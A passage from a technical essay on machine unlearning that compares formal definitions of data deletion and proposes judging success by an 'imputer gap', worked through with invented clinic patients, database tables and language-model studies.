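These uncertainties don't justify the simpler goal of a model that gets every question about the forgotten records wrong. The retrained models in the study by Khan and colleagues answered between 77 and 85 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly, because they had learned enough from other questions. Pushing an unlearned model below that level removes knowledge that it did not get from the forget set.

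On TOFU, one procedure did reach zero, meaning the model revealed no forgotten fact when asked directly. The procedure trains the model to do badly on the forgotten answers while trying to preserve the others. But the model's score on retained questions, which measures how much of the correct answer it reproduces, fell from 0.995 to 0.540. Kim and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the retrained model would be to give the unlearned model's answers. The retrained model's own answers scored 0.86 and this procedure's scored 0.006, so they were very different from those of a model never trained on the fictional authors.

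An accuracy of zero on forgotten patients can even reveal their diagnoses. Suppose the clinic's model only has to say whether a patient has heart failure, and the clinic adjusts it until it is wrong about every forgotten patient. An acquaintance who knows that a patient asked to be forgotten can then reverse the model's answer to learn her diagnosis. Probabilities can reveal it too. If a retrained model would give her true diagnosis a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it 0.01, the retraining gap is −5.6 bits for someone who believes the model. But someone who knows how the clinic unlearns would take such a low probability as a sign that the diagnosis is correct.

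## Definitions of deletion that limit what can be inferred

An unlearned model can match a retrained one exactly and still help an acquaintance guess the diagnosis of a patient whose record was deleted. Some database researchers and cryptographers have therefore defined deletion in a way that limits what can be inferred. They disagree about whose inferences to limit and what to compare them with.

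### No easier to infer than before it was there

The existing definition closest to an imputer standard comes from database research. In *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) require that after a value is erased, nobody can infer more about it from the database than they could have before it was entered. They call this pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence. It is weaker than Dalenius's goal because it permits inferences about the value that the database already allowed before the value was entered.

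Their example is a table of names, cities and telephone area codes, in which everyone who lives in Irvine, California, has the area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code, 949, and later her city, Irvine. If she then deletes only the area code, her city still narrows it down to two possibilities. Nobody could have worked that out before she entered the area code, because her city wasn't in the table yet. The database therefore has to delete the city as well. If she had entered the city first, the database could keep it.

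The definition relies on rules that the database owner declares in advance. Each rule names a value, the other values it depends on, and a query that picks out the rows to which the rule applies. The rule states that the values are dependent, but not how strongly. Let $\mathrm{dep}(c \mid S)$ be the set of declared dependencies through which someone could infer the value $c$ when the database is in state $S$, including chains of several dependencies. If $S_{\text{in}}$ is the database when $c$ arrived and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the database after the erasure, the requirement is

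$$\mathrm{dep}(c \mid S_{\text{out}} + c) \subseteq \mathrm{dep}(c \mid S_{\text{in}}).$$

$S_{\text{out}} + c$ is the database after erasure with the erased value $c$ put back. The value is restored only for the comparison. A dependency counts only if all its values are present, so without $c$ the left-hand side would always be empty.

To erase a value, the database proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the declared dependencies that involve the value, then those that involve any value on that list, and so on.
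2. It drops every dependency whose values were all in the database before the erased one. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that only a dependency with at least one later value can violate the requirement.
3. For each remaining dependency, it deletes one of the values from which someone could infer the erased one.
4. It protects each of these extra deletions in the same way, since someone who can infer a deleted city can infer the area code from it.

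Totals and other derived figures do not have to be deleted, because the database can recompute them without the erased value. Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard in general, but an efficient method exists for rules that do not form cycles.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on five databases, erasing 100 random values of each kind that their rules covered. They compared their method with one that also deletes as little as possible but ignores the order in which values arrived. The average numbers of extra deletions per erased value were:

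| Database | With the order of arrival | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.29 | 321.1 |
| Synthetic US tax records | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Campus sensors | 5.43 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference submissions | 3.78 | 74.5 |
| Customers, suppliers and orders | 17.63 | 722.2 |

On Twitter, most of the data that depends on a given post was there before the post, so it can stay when the post is deleted. In the tax data, each person's values were added at the same time, so knowing the order doesn't reduce how much other data has to be deleted.

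The figures are also low because the researchers wrote few rules, with 11 for nearly 22 million Twitter values and five for the sensors. In general, the more values the rules linked to an erased one, the more the database had to delete. Covering everything that helps to predict a tweet's location would take far more than 11 rules, and how much the database would then have to delete is unknown.

### A deleted pay band

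A later paper from the same group, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, uses a company's staff table to show how much a deletion can leave behind. The fifth employee has asked the company to delete her pay band, which was B4. Leaving out the column for location, the table then reads:

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Pay band |
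|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | 10 | B4 |
| 2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | 10 | B4 |
| 3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | 10 | B5 |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Reliability engineer | L4 | 12 | B4 |
| 5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | 10 | (deleted) |

The company has declared three dependencies. Team and title predict the pay band, because the company standardises pay for each kind of job within a team. Level also predicts the pay band. Manager predicts level, because each manager supervises a narrow range of levels.

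Anyone who can read the table can still infer the deleted value. The three other employees at level L4 are all in band B4, so the employee whose band was deleted almost certainly is too. Deleting her level as well would not be enough, because two of her manager's three other engineers are at L4, which again suggests B4. Her team and title also suggest B4.

Suppose her other details arrived after her pay band. Under the 2025 definition, the company then has to delete her level, her manager and either her team or her title, which blocks all three declared routes. But three of the four remaining employees are in band B4, so someone who knew nothing else about her would still give B4 a probability of about 0.75. The rules don't cover how common each band is.

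If the company entered her pay band last, as it might for a new employee, the definition requires no extra deletions. Her level revealed her pay band before it was in the table and may still reveal it after it is deleted. The guarantee is therefore weakest for values that were predictable from the start.

Extra deletions can themselves reveal information. In a variation from the 2026 paper, team and title predict pay only for bands B3 and above, and the company blanks them only for those bands. A reader who sees the blanks can conclude that the missing band is probably B3 or higher. If there are six equally common bands, the blanks raise the probability of B4 from one in six to one in four, a gain of 0.58 bits. More is revealed about an employee in band B1, although the company leaves her team and title in place. Their presence shows that her band is B1 or B2, which raises the probability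 of the right answer to one half, a gain of 1.58 bits. The company could avoid this by blanking team and title for everyone who deletes a pay band, but it would then delete more than the dependencies require.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore propose, as a research goal, a guarantee that covers the remaining data $V$ and the pattern of deletions $P$, both of which an attacker sees. It would limit how far $V$ and $P$ together can move the attacker's belief about the deleted value from a stated starting point. If that starting point is the imputer's prediction and the movement is measured as a ratio of probabilities, the guarantee limits the imputer gap. None of the existing systems they survey, including their own from 2025, controls what the pattern of deletions reveals.

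### What the guarantee assumes

The 2025 definition assumes an honest database owner who keeps no secret copy of the data. It also assumes that the owner has declared every dependency that matters. The 2026 paper calls the effect of missing rules "slack". If $\Sigma$ is the set of declared dependencies and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all real ones, a guarantee could take the form

$$\mathrm{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma^*) \le \mathrm{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma) + \mathrm{Slack}(V, P; \Sigma^* \setminus \Sigma).$$

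A deletion procedure can control the first term on the right, but somebody has to estimate the second or report it as a remaining risk. This is harder when rules are either present or absent, because an owner who leaves out many weak dependencies may miss a strong clue they form together.

The guarantee can also lapse if new employees' records turn a loose link between manager and level into a reliable one, or if the company trains a better model on the same table. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the database would have to keep checking and repairing old deletions, and they know of no practical way to do this.

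### Before insertion is not the same as after retraining

A retrained model uses today's retained data $R$, including records that arrived after the forgotten one. The pre-insertion standard refers to the data at the time the record arrived, which one can call $R_0$. If nobody from that time has left since, $R_0$ is part of $R$, and someone who reasons correctly from each set of data predicts the patient's value with

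$$\mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v, R_0] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v, R].$$

In this sense, the pre-insertion standard lies between the imputer and the imputer that also has the retained data.

The two standards differ for the patient with an identical twin. If the twin joined the clinic a year after the patient, a model retrained today may reveal the patient's genetic variant, but nobody could have inferred it from the twin when the patient's own record arrived. To meet the pre-insertion standard, the clinic would have to remove the twin's variant too, although the twin never asked for that. If the twin had joined first, the clinic could keep the twin's variant even though it reveals the patient's. Two patients with the same records and relatives can therefore get different protection depending on whether they or their relatives joined the clinic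 first.

The standard would be hard to meet for population patterns. If the clinic had seen few similar women when the patient arrived and has seen thousands since, its model now predicts heart failure in such women much better. Undoing that improvement would mean discarding most of what the clinic has learned. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only declared dependencies between particular values, and in 2025 they left extending this approach to trained models as an open question.

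### Who must be unable to tell what

Cryptographers have defined deletion in terms of three parties: a user, Alice, who asks for deletion; a company that holds her data; and everybody else. They assume the company is honest and wants to know whether its own procedures delete properly. The definitions differ in who must be unable to tell that the company ever held Alice's data.

The strictest answer is everyone. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare the real world with one in which Alice never contacts the company. After her deletion, nobody who examines the company's memory together with everything that other people have received from it may be able to tell the two worlds apart:

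$$(\text{memory},\ \text{others' view})_{\text{Alice deletes}} \;\approx\; (\text{memory},\ \text{others' view})_{\text{Alice silent}}.$$

Deletion-compliance covers traces that a simple deletion leaves behind. For example, if a company stores files one after another and removes one, the gap reveals the file's size and perhaps its owner. To comply, the company can use history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory depends only on their current contents.

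Deletion-compliance also restricts what the company does before any deletion. If Bob reads a message Alice posted, he will remember it after she deletes it, so what he has seen differs from what he would have seen had she never posted. The company therefore can't show her data to anyone, even if she never asks for deletion. This rules out running a public bulletin board or publishing exact sums, which would include her number. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for companies that pass data on to others, such as a small storage firm that rents space from a large one. The small firm complies if it forwards each deletion request and the large one deletes properly.

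Perfect retraining doesn't satisfy this definition if anyone has used the original model, because that model's answers may have depended on Alice's data. Garg and colleagues give an example of a company that trains a model and deletes records from it, but Godin and Lamontagne (2022) point out in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* that this company has no public interface for predictions.

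Godin and Lamontagne regard such secrecy as a separate matter from deletion. In their definition, the company may keep only what others already know. After the deletion, a simulator that sees only the other users' dealings with the company must be able to produce a convincing copy of the company's memory:

$$\text{memory} \;\approx\; \mathrm{Sim}(\text{others' view}).$$

They illustrate the difference with a company that gives each new user a random ticket and tells them whether the number of current users is odd or even. If Alice joins just before Bob, she changes the answer he gets. This violates the definition of Garg and colleagues, because what Bob sees depends on her. But once Alice has left and the company has removed her ticket and lowered its count, its memory contains only the other users' tickets and their number. A simulator can reconstruct both from what those users saw.

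Perfect retraining satisfies this definition if the company keeps nothing except the retained data, all of which came from other people. A company that never deletes anything and sends its entire memory to every user also satisfies it, because the simulator can copy the memory from those messages. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this loophole but set it aside because they are concerned with honest companies.

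Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023) saw this loophole as a problem in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. Under the simulation definition, a bulletin board that records who has read what could keep Alice's posts forever once somebody had read them. The board that Godin and Lamontagne studied keeps no such records, so it has to delete her posts. Cohen and colleagues propose *deletion-as-control*, which lets the company use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its memory may depend on her only through what other people have already done in response to her.

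To test this, one records everything that other people sent to the company and replays it in a world without Alice. If Bob copied Alice's post onto the board, the replay includes his copy, so the company may keep it. It must then be possible to explain the company's memory without Alice, by random choices that would have led to exactly the same memory in the replay. These alternative choices must also look like ordinary random choices, up to the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of differential privacy.

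A company could keep a random string of bits and, whenever a user sends a string of the same length, flip its own bits wherever the user's string has a 1. Even if the company ignores deletion requests, it satisfies the definition perfectly, because a different random starting string, just as likely as the real one, would have produced the same memory if Alice had never sent hers.

Deletion-as-control similarly allows a clinic to train a model with differential privacy, throw away the data and ignore every later request for deletion. Each patient had so little effect on the model that the clinic can account for it without her data. Definitions based on retraining don't allow this. If all the patients asked for deletion, those definitions would require a model about as useless as an untrained one. Deletion-as-control would let the clinic keep its accurate model, because it examines one patient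 at a time and replays what everyone else contributed, including patients who have since asked for deletion.

Perfect retraining also satisfies deletion-as-control. So do a bulletin board and an exact sum, if the company properly removes Alice's contribution. But the definition does not limit what others can infer about her. Bob may keep his copy of her post, and the clinic's retained data may include data about her twin.

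### Requests that depend on earlier releases

The definitions based on retraining have another weakness if people decide what to delete after seeing a model. *Forget Unlearning*, by Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah, gives an example with sums. A dataset contains either $-2$, $-1$ and $2$, or $-2$, $1$ and $2$, and its owner publishes the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The owner deletes those numbers and publishes the sum of the rest, which is equivalent to perfect retraining.

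In the first dataset, the sum is $-1$, the people with negative numbers leave, and the new sum is $2$. In the second, the sum is $1$, the people with positive numbers leave, and the new sum is $-2$. The datasets differed only in the middle record, which is gone in both cases, but someone who knows how people react can tell from the second sum alone whether that record was $-1$ or $1$.

Chourasia and Shah therefore drop retraining as the reference. They require each release after a deletion to be close to something that does not depend on the deleted record, even if people choose their requests in response to earlier releases. A useless procedure that always returns the same untrained model passes this test, as they think it should, although it fails any definition based on retraining. They also forbid the company from storing secret intermediate results between releases. Some fast unlearning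 methods store such results to save work, but these can carry information about a deleted record into later models.

Perfect retraining fails this definition, as the sums show, and so does a bulletin board. Suppose Alice posts about either Bob or Charlie and later deletes the post, and the person she mentioned then leaves the board. Anyone who looks at the board afterward can tell whom she wrote about by seeing which of the two is missing.

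*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Aloni Cohen, Refael Kohen, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer, raises two objections to Chourasia and Shah's definition. The first is that it applies to each release separately. A company could publish a random string of bits $z$ and, after Alice deletes her record $x$, publish $z \oplus x$. Each string looks random, but anyone who has both can combine them to recover $x$. Chourasia and Shah deliberately exclude attackers who kept an earlier release, because they think the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the deletion request. The second objection is that the definition may use all the remaining records as its reference, so it isn't designed to protect the people in them.

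The same survey covers a weaker version of deletion-compliance, proposed by Gao and colleagues. If Alice contributes two records and deletes one, others may know that a deletion took place but must not be able to tell which record she deleted. Exact sums and bulletin boards still fail this definition because both reveal the deleted record.

### People who stayed

All these definitions concern the person whose data is deleted, but the deletion can also expose someone whose data remains. Suppose a clinic has 23 patients and publishes their median length of stay. Ten stayed one day, twelve stayed nine days, and Bob's stay was somewhere in between. The median is the twelfth value in order, which is nine. One of the nine-day patients then asks for deletion, and the clinic recomputes and publishes the new median. With 22 patients left, it takes the eleventh value as the median, which is the length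 of Bob's stay.

Because an exact median always reveals somebody's value, Cohen, Kohen, Nissim and Stemmer looked for a task that is safe as long as nobody leaves. In their task, the data contain ordinary records and blank ones. The number of blank records determines which batch of counting questions about the ordinary records the data holder has to answer. The answers may be approximate, and a single batch is small enough to answer with differential privacy.

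An attacker who owns the blank records deletes them one by one, so the data holder has to process successive batches. The combined answers let the attacker reconstruct almost all the ordinary records. The attacker may need very few blank records relative to the size of the dataset, though stricter privacy for the single release increases the number. Any algorithm that keeps its answers correct after each deletion leaks data in this way.

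The task is artificial, and the result does not show that ordinary models behave this way. However, Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning made many retained photographs easier to identify.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proposes a definition that limits what deletions add to the first release. Let $A(D)$ be that release, and let $A(D, y_1, \dots, y_i)$ be the release after the deletion of records $y_1$ to $y_i$. The algorithm is $k$-undeleted-safe if a single simulator can imitate the whole sequence for every dataset and every choice of up to $k$ deleted records, given only the first release and those records:

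$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k) \;\approx\; \big(A(D),\ A(D, y_1),\ \dots,\ A(D, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big).$$

An attacker who owns the deleted records and has seen the first release could then have produced the later releases without help, so they give the attacker no new information about Bob. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker use outside knowledge about the data and choose whom to delete based on earlier releases.

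An exact sum passes, because anyone can subtract the deleted number from the old total. A bulletin board also passes. The median fails, because nobody could work out how long Bob stayed from the first median and the deleted patient's record. For such cases, a relaxed version gives the simulator some additional information about the data, ideally protected by differential privacy.

The definition also permits a form of privacy that adds less error. A clinic can add noise to a sum once and then subtract the exact contribution of each patient who leaves. This protects the patients who stay, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. If the clinic also wanted to protect those who leave, the error would have to grow at least with the logarithm of that number. The same approach works for any model that depends on the data only through a few sums, such as ridge regression, with the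 clinic publishing and updating noisy versions of those sums.

This definition does not limit what the first release reveals about anyone. It also does not protect the person who leaves, on the grounds that she can weigh the danger herself. It does not require the clinic to forget her, so a clinic that published one model and ignored every deletion request would satisfy it. The definition can therefore only supplement one that requires forgetting. For sums, a clinic can satisfy the definition and match perfect retraining at the same time, but for the median and the artificial task it cannot do both.

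| Definition | What it limits | Reference | Does perfect retraining satisfy it? | Does it allow exact sums and public bulletin boards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning as imitation of retraining | Difference in the new model | A model retrained on the retained data | Yes | Sums yes; boards are outside its scope |
| Pre-insertion equivalence (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Inference through declared dependencies | The database when the value arrived | Not if later records help | Sums yes, if recomputed; for boards, it depends on the declared rules |
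| Deletion-compliance (Garg and colleagues) | Traces in the company's memory and in what others saw | A world in which the user stayed silent | No, if others saw the original model | No |
| Hiding which record went (Gao and colleagues) | Others' ability to tell which of two records the user deleted | Deletion of the other record | No | No |
| Simulation from others' views (Godin and Lamontagne) | What the company's memory holds | What other users saw | Yes | Yes |
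| Deletion-as-control (Cohen and colleagues) | The user's effect on the company's memory | A replay of others' messages without the user | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion under adaptive requests (*Forget Unlearning*) | What each later release reveals about the deleted record | Anything independent of that record | No | No |
| Undeleted-safety (*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*) | What deletions reveal about people who stay | The first release and the deleted records | For sums, but not for medians | Yes |

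## Should success be defined by what an imputer could predict?

Existing definitions of deletion do not require that an attacker with the unlearned model do no better than an imputer, although pre-insertion equivalence comes close. The argument for requiring this has four steps:

1. People ask for deletion because they want to keep something about themselves confidential.
2. Confidentiality depends on what others can learn about a person.
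3. What the population already reveals about her is not the model's doing.
4. Therefore only what an attacker learns beyond that counts, and unlearning has succeeded when the imputer gap is zero.

The argument fits what many patients fear. A patient who worries that an acquaintance will discover her diagnosis does not care about the clinic's model weights or how a retrained model would have behaved. However, each step of the argument has problems.

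### Deletion as confidentiality

Some law treats deletion as a way of controlling what others can find. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 ruling in which the European Union's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from people in the EU who searched for a person's name. Google did not necessarily have to erase the underlying data.

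But people also delete things that were never secret. Cohen and colleagues' definition, deletion-as-control, covers posts that everybody on a bulletin board has already read. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues suggest that if a clinic used a patient's record without her permission, removing the record may settle her complaint, even if the model can still infer her diagnosis from the records of patients who consented.

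The imputer standard gives these people very little. Suppose a patient has typical heart failure and the original model reveals nothing about her that an acquaintance could not have guessed. The imputer gap is then zero before the clinic does anything, so the clinic could ignore her request and still claim success.

A defender of the standard can reasonably reply that it only covers requests made for confidentiality, which are common in medicine. But then the standard can't serve as the definition of success for unlearning in general.

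### What others can learn

Confidentiality seems to depend on what others can learn, and a model may contain more than its answers show. *Position* describes models that stop answering questions about forgotten data but can start again after someone trains them a little further or stores their weights at lower precision. Khan and colleagues recovered answers just by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, their unlearned models then answered 25 per cent of the forgotten questions, compared with 6 per cent for the retrained model.

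These results show that a model's ordinary answers are a poor guide to what others can learn from it. The imputer gap therefore has to be defined for the most capable attacker, including anyone who rewords questions or retrains the model. Tests with weaker attacks will understate the gap.

Output filters raise another difficulty because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a system may have to keep information in order to recognise and block it. A clinic that wants to stop its model from revealing a patient's diagnosis might keep a list containing her name and diagnosis. Her acquaintance learns nothing, but an employee or a thief could read the list. The defender can count these people among the "others" too, but the standard then has to cover the clinic's whole system, not just its model.

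### What the population already reveals

The word "already" is a problem in the third step, because a model trained on thousands of patients may be the first source to show that a certain combination of symptoms usually means heart failure. In that case, nobody had learned this from the population before the clinic released the model.

An ideal imputer uses the true population distribution, so such discoveries do not count when it is the baseline, even though they help an attacker who had no other way to learn them. The third step is true only if the imputer uses only information that was public before the release. But then every general discovery adds to the gap, and deleting one patient's record will hardly reduce it.

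### Responsibility for other people's records

Even if the first three steps are correct, the conclusion does not follow. An attacker may learn about a patient from the population, her own record, or the records of particular people connected with her. A clinic that deletes her record and retrains has removed everything that came from it, but may also have to do something about her relatives' records to bring the imputer gap to zero.

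Some standards require this. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues) compares a real release with one made from a "scrubbed" dataset, and lets the user of the definition choose what to scrub. In one of its examples, several schools contribute their students' data to a study. A school may want a guarantee that the study reveals no more about any of its students than if the whole school had stayed out. Similarly, a clinic could compare its model with one retrained without data from the patient or any of her relatives.

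The argument for the imputer must therefore also assume that the clinic is responsible for what people can infer about a patient from other patients' records. Splitting the imputer gap into two parts shows why this assumption matters.

### Splitting the imputer gap

With $p_U$, $p_R$ and $p_I$ as before, for the unlearned model, the retrained model and the imputer,

$$\underbrace{\log_2 \frac{p_U}{p_I}}_{\text{imputer gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{p_U}{p_R}}_{\text{retraining gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{p_R}{p_I}}_{\text{retrained model's own imputer gap}}.$$

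A positive retraining gap means that unlearning left behind some of what the patient's record contributed, and a better unlearning procedure can close the gap. The retrained model's imputer gap comes from other people's data and would be the same if the patient had never visited the clinic. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no general bound on the imputer gap is smaller than everything there is to learn about $t$. Guaranteeing a small gap requires assumptions about the distribution or limits on the training method.

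The imputer gap alone can also miss a failure, because its two parts may cancel. Suppose a patient's symptoms point away from her true diagnosis. An imputer with public statistics gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.05. An attacker with the retrained model knows more about such symptoms and gives it only 0.02. If an attacker with the unlearned model gives it 0.05, the imputer gap is zero, but the retraining gap is 1.32 bits, which may come from her own record.

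### Three patients

The three examples below, each with an invented patient, show when the choice of reference matters. Each probability is the one a well-informed attacker would assign to the true value.

The typical patient has a textbook case of heart failure. The imputer and an attacker with the retrained model both give her diagnosis a probability of 0.90, and an attacker with the original model gives it 0.93.

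The atypical patient has a disease that is rare among people with her symptoms. The imputer and the retrained model both lead to a probability of 0.05 that she has it. The original model has memorised her record, which raises the probability to 0.80. A poor unlearning procedure lowers it to 0.40.

The third patient carries a genetic variant found in 2 per cent of the population, and her identical twin's record stays in the data. The imputer does not have the twin's result, so it gives the variant a probability of 0.02. The retrained model has partly memorised the twin's record, so an attacker who knows the two are twins can use it to assign the variant a probability of 0.50. With the original model, which was trained on both records, the attacker's probability rises to 0.95.

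| Patient and model | Attacker's probability | Retraining gap (bits) | Retrained model's own imputer gap (bits) | Imputer gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, original | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Typical, retrained | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypical, original | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Atypical, poorly unlearned | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Atypical, retrained | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin, original | 0.95 | 0.93 | 4.64 | 5.57 |
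| Twin, retrained | 0.50 | 0 | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The typical patient's diagnosis is the easiest to guess after retraining, even though the original model held almost no information specific to her that needed removing. Measuring failure by the number of correct guesses about forgotten patients would therefore wrongly make her case the clinic's worst unlearning failure.

For the atypical patient, the poor procedure halves the attacker's probability but removes only one of the four bits. If the model must choose between two answers, it may now give the wrong one, and an accuracy test would count her record as forgotten. Comparison with either the imputer or the retrained model shows that three bits remain.

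The two standards differ only for the twin. Perfect retraining removes 0.93 of the 5.57 bits and leaves 4.64, so the clinic has succeeded completely when judged against a retrained model but mostly failed when judged against the imputer.

Language models provide real examples of this. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They then looked for passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They removed these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, but the new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages.

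Some of the passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data or shared shorter stretches of text with other documents, which makes them like the twin. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, and are more like the typical patient. The retrained model completes both kinds, so comparing the unlearned model with it cannot separate them. An imputer can separate them, because it could continue a sequence of numbers but not a distinctive paragraph.

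When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the retrained model could still reproduce only about 1 per cent of the passages. Removing more of the related text brought the retrained model closer to an imputer. But in the clinic, removing partial matches would mean deleting the records of people who never asked for it.

### The model's output and the attacker's belief

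The probabilities for the three patients are an attacker's beliefs, which can differ greatly from a model's outputs. Suppose the clinic over-erases the atypical patient's record by forcing the model to output 0.50 for any forgotten patient, whatever the diagnosis. An attacker who knows how the clinic unlearns can learn nothing about her diagnosis from that output, even though it seems to leak 3.32 bits when measured against the imputer's 0.05.

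Bayes' rule shows why. If $o$ is the model's output, then

$$\frac{\Pr[t \mid v, o]}{\Pr[\text{not } t \mid v, o]} \;=\; \frac{\Pr[t \mid v]}{\Pr[\text{not } t \mid v]} \times \frac{\Pr[o \mid t, v]}{\Pr[o \mid \text{not } t, v]}.$$

The model outputs 0.50 whether or not the patient has the disease, so the last fraction is 1. The attacker starts at odds of 1 to 19 and stays there, which is a probability of 0.05. The true imputer gap is zero. (The unusual output may still reveal that she asked to be forgotten.)

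Now suppose the procedure is less thorough, and the model outputs 0.50 for 90 per cent of the forgotten patients who have the disease and 10 per cent of those who do not. Seeing that output now multiplies the attacker's odds that a patient has the disease by nine. The attacker's probability rises to 0.32, and the imputer gap is 2.68 bits.

An evaluator must therefore know how often the procedure leads to each output for patients with and without the disease. This requires repeated runs on records whose true values the evaluator knows, much like the per-record membership test of Hayes and colleagues. Comparing a single printed probability with the imputer's is easier, but in this example it gives 3.32 bits for both procedures.

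### The dispute over population inference

Researchers disagree about whether learning something about a person from other people's data can violate her privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Mark Bun, Cynthia Dwork and eight others use a smoker called Mr S to make the same point as the example of Alice and her insurer. Studies from before Mr S was born imply that he has a higher risk of cancer. They argue that if this inference violated his privacy, science itself would be a privacy attack.

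Bassily and colleagues start from the same position. In their example, everybody's measurement lies close to a hidden parameter that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a study publishes its value. The attacker gains one bit about any one person, and that information comes from the population, as it does in the example of the unknown share of women who have heart failure.

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, agrees about the facts but draws a different conclusion. He built a simple classifier from counts of people's characteristics, after adding the noise that differential privacy requires. On a census dataset, it predicted marital status with more than 80 per cent confidence for about a quarter of the people. Across the datasets and hidden values he tried, predictions this confident were up to 85 per cent accurate. On the census data, the classifier did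 about as well on people whose records it had never used.

Cormode says that what counts as an attack is "in the eye of the beholder", whether or not the victim's record was in the data. He argues that an attacker would never pay for a genetic study costing millions but can use its published results for free. Jayaraman and Evans add that such inferences are harmless "science" only if the attacker already knows the distribution. They also note that people may be able to avoid the risk of contributing their own data, but generally cannot avoid the risk from imputation.

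Both sides can be right about Mr S. No study misused his record, but an insurer may know more about him because of a study's finding. If that is concerning, it is a reason to restrict who can use the finding or for what purpose. Unlearning can't help him, because he has no record to delete. A large imputer gap of this kind may be an argument against releasing a model, but it does not show that unlearning failed.

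The twin is a harder case for those who defend statistical inference. Bun, Dwork and their colleagues distinguish learning that smoking causes cancer from learning the medical details of individual patients in the dataset. The attacker who raises the probability of the patient's variant from 0.02 to 0.50 has extracted part of the twin's record from the clinic's model, not a general fact about genetics, and would be back at 0.02 if the clinic removed that record. By their distinction, this is a breach of the twin's privacy that also exposes the patient.

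Slides published by the National Academies contrast learning about a population with learning how one person differs from it. By that test, the inference about the patient is not population inference either, because the population figure is 2 per cent and the attacker has learned that she probably differs from most people. But the information came from somebody else's record, so deleting hers does not remove it.

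This suggests a remedy both sides could accept. If the clinic trains with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and only the twin's record depends on the patient's variant, then an attacker with the retrained model can reach at most $0.02 \times e^{0.1}$, or about 0.022. The remaining gap falls from 4.64 bits to at most about 0.14. Differential privacy would not help Mr S, because the link between smoking and cancer does not depend on any one record.

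All 4.64 bits are a risk that comes from the model, by the reasoning of Cormode and of Jayaraman and Evans. Bogen and colleagues report that Californian regulators also treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone. If the clinic has stored a guess about the patient's variant, she may be able to have it deleted. If the model could produce such a guess but none has been stored, Bogen and colleagues consider blocking the output more suitable than deleting records.

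### What the deletion is for

The right reference depends on why someone wants the data deleted. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* for three uses: protecting privacy, removing biases and correcting the effects of wrong labels. For privacy, they want the error on forgotten records to be only as high as a retrained model's, since a higher error could reveal who asked to be forgotten. For removing biases, they want that error to be as high as possible, because the model should never repeat the forgotten labels.

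#### Confidentiality

A patient who wants to keep her diagnosis secret needs to know both parts of the imputer gap. The retraining gap shows whether the clinic has removed the influence of her own record. The rest of the gap shows how much other people's records still expose her, and whether she should also ask the clinic to restrict the model's answers. A clinic that reported only a successful retraining would give the patient with the twin a false sense of safety.

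Kurmanji and colleagues approximate the retrained reference without retraining. Their procedure saves a copy of the model after each round of unlearning. At the end, it measures the final model's error on unseen records of the same kind as the forgotten ones and returns the saved copy whose error on the forgotten records is closest to that figure. This works for groups, but it could miss the atypical patient. If most of the forgotten patients are typical, the average error may be right even though an attacker still gives her rare disease a probability of 0.40.

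#### Control

If a patient simply no longer wants the clinic to use her record, the retrained model is the natural reference. It differs most clearly from the imputer standard when many people withdraw at once. If every heart failure patient in the training data withdrew, a retrained model would have no examples of the disease to learn from. But an ideal imputer would predict heart failure as well as before, because the population would still have the same symptoms and diseases. By the imputer standard, the clinic could therefore keep almost everything it had learned from the patients who withdrew.

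*Position* accepts that an unlearned model must lose any ability it owes to the forget set, even a useful one. Its example is a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the company later has to remove this material, the model should fail on the same problems and also become as weak on new problems as a model that never had the material. An imputer that predicts the missing text of the original solutions does not measure this general skill.

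#### Copyright

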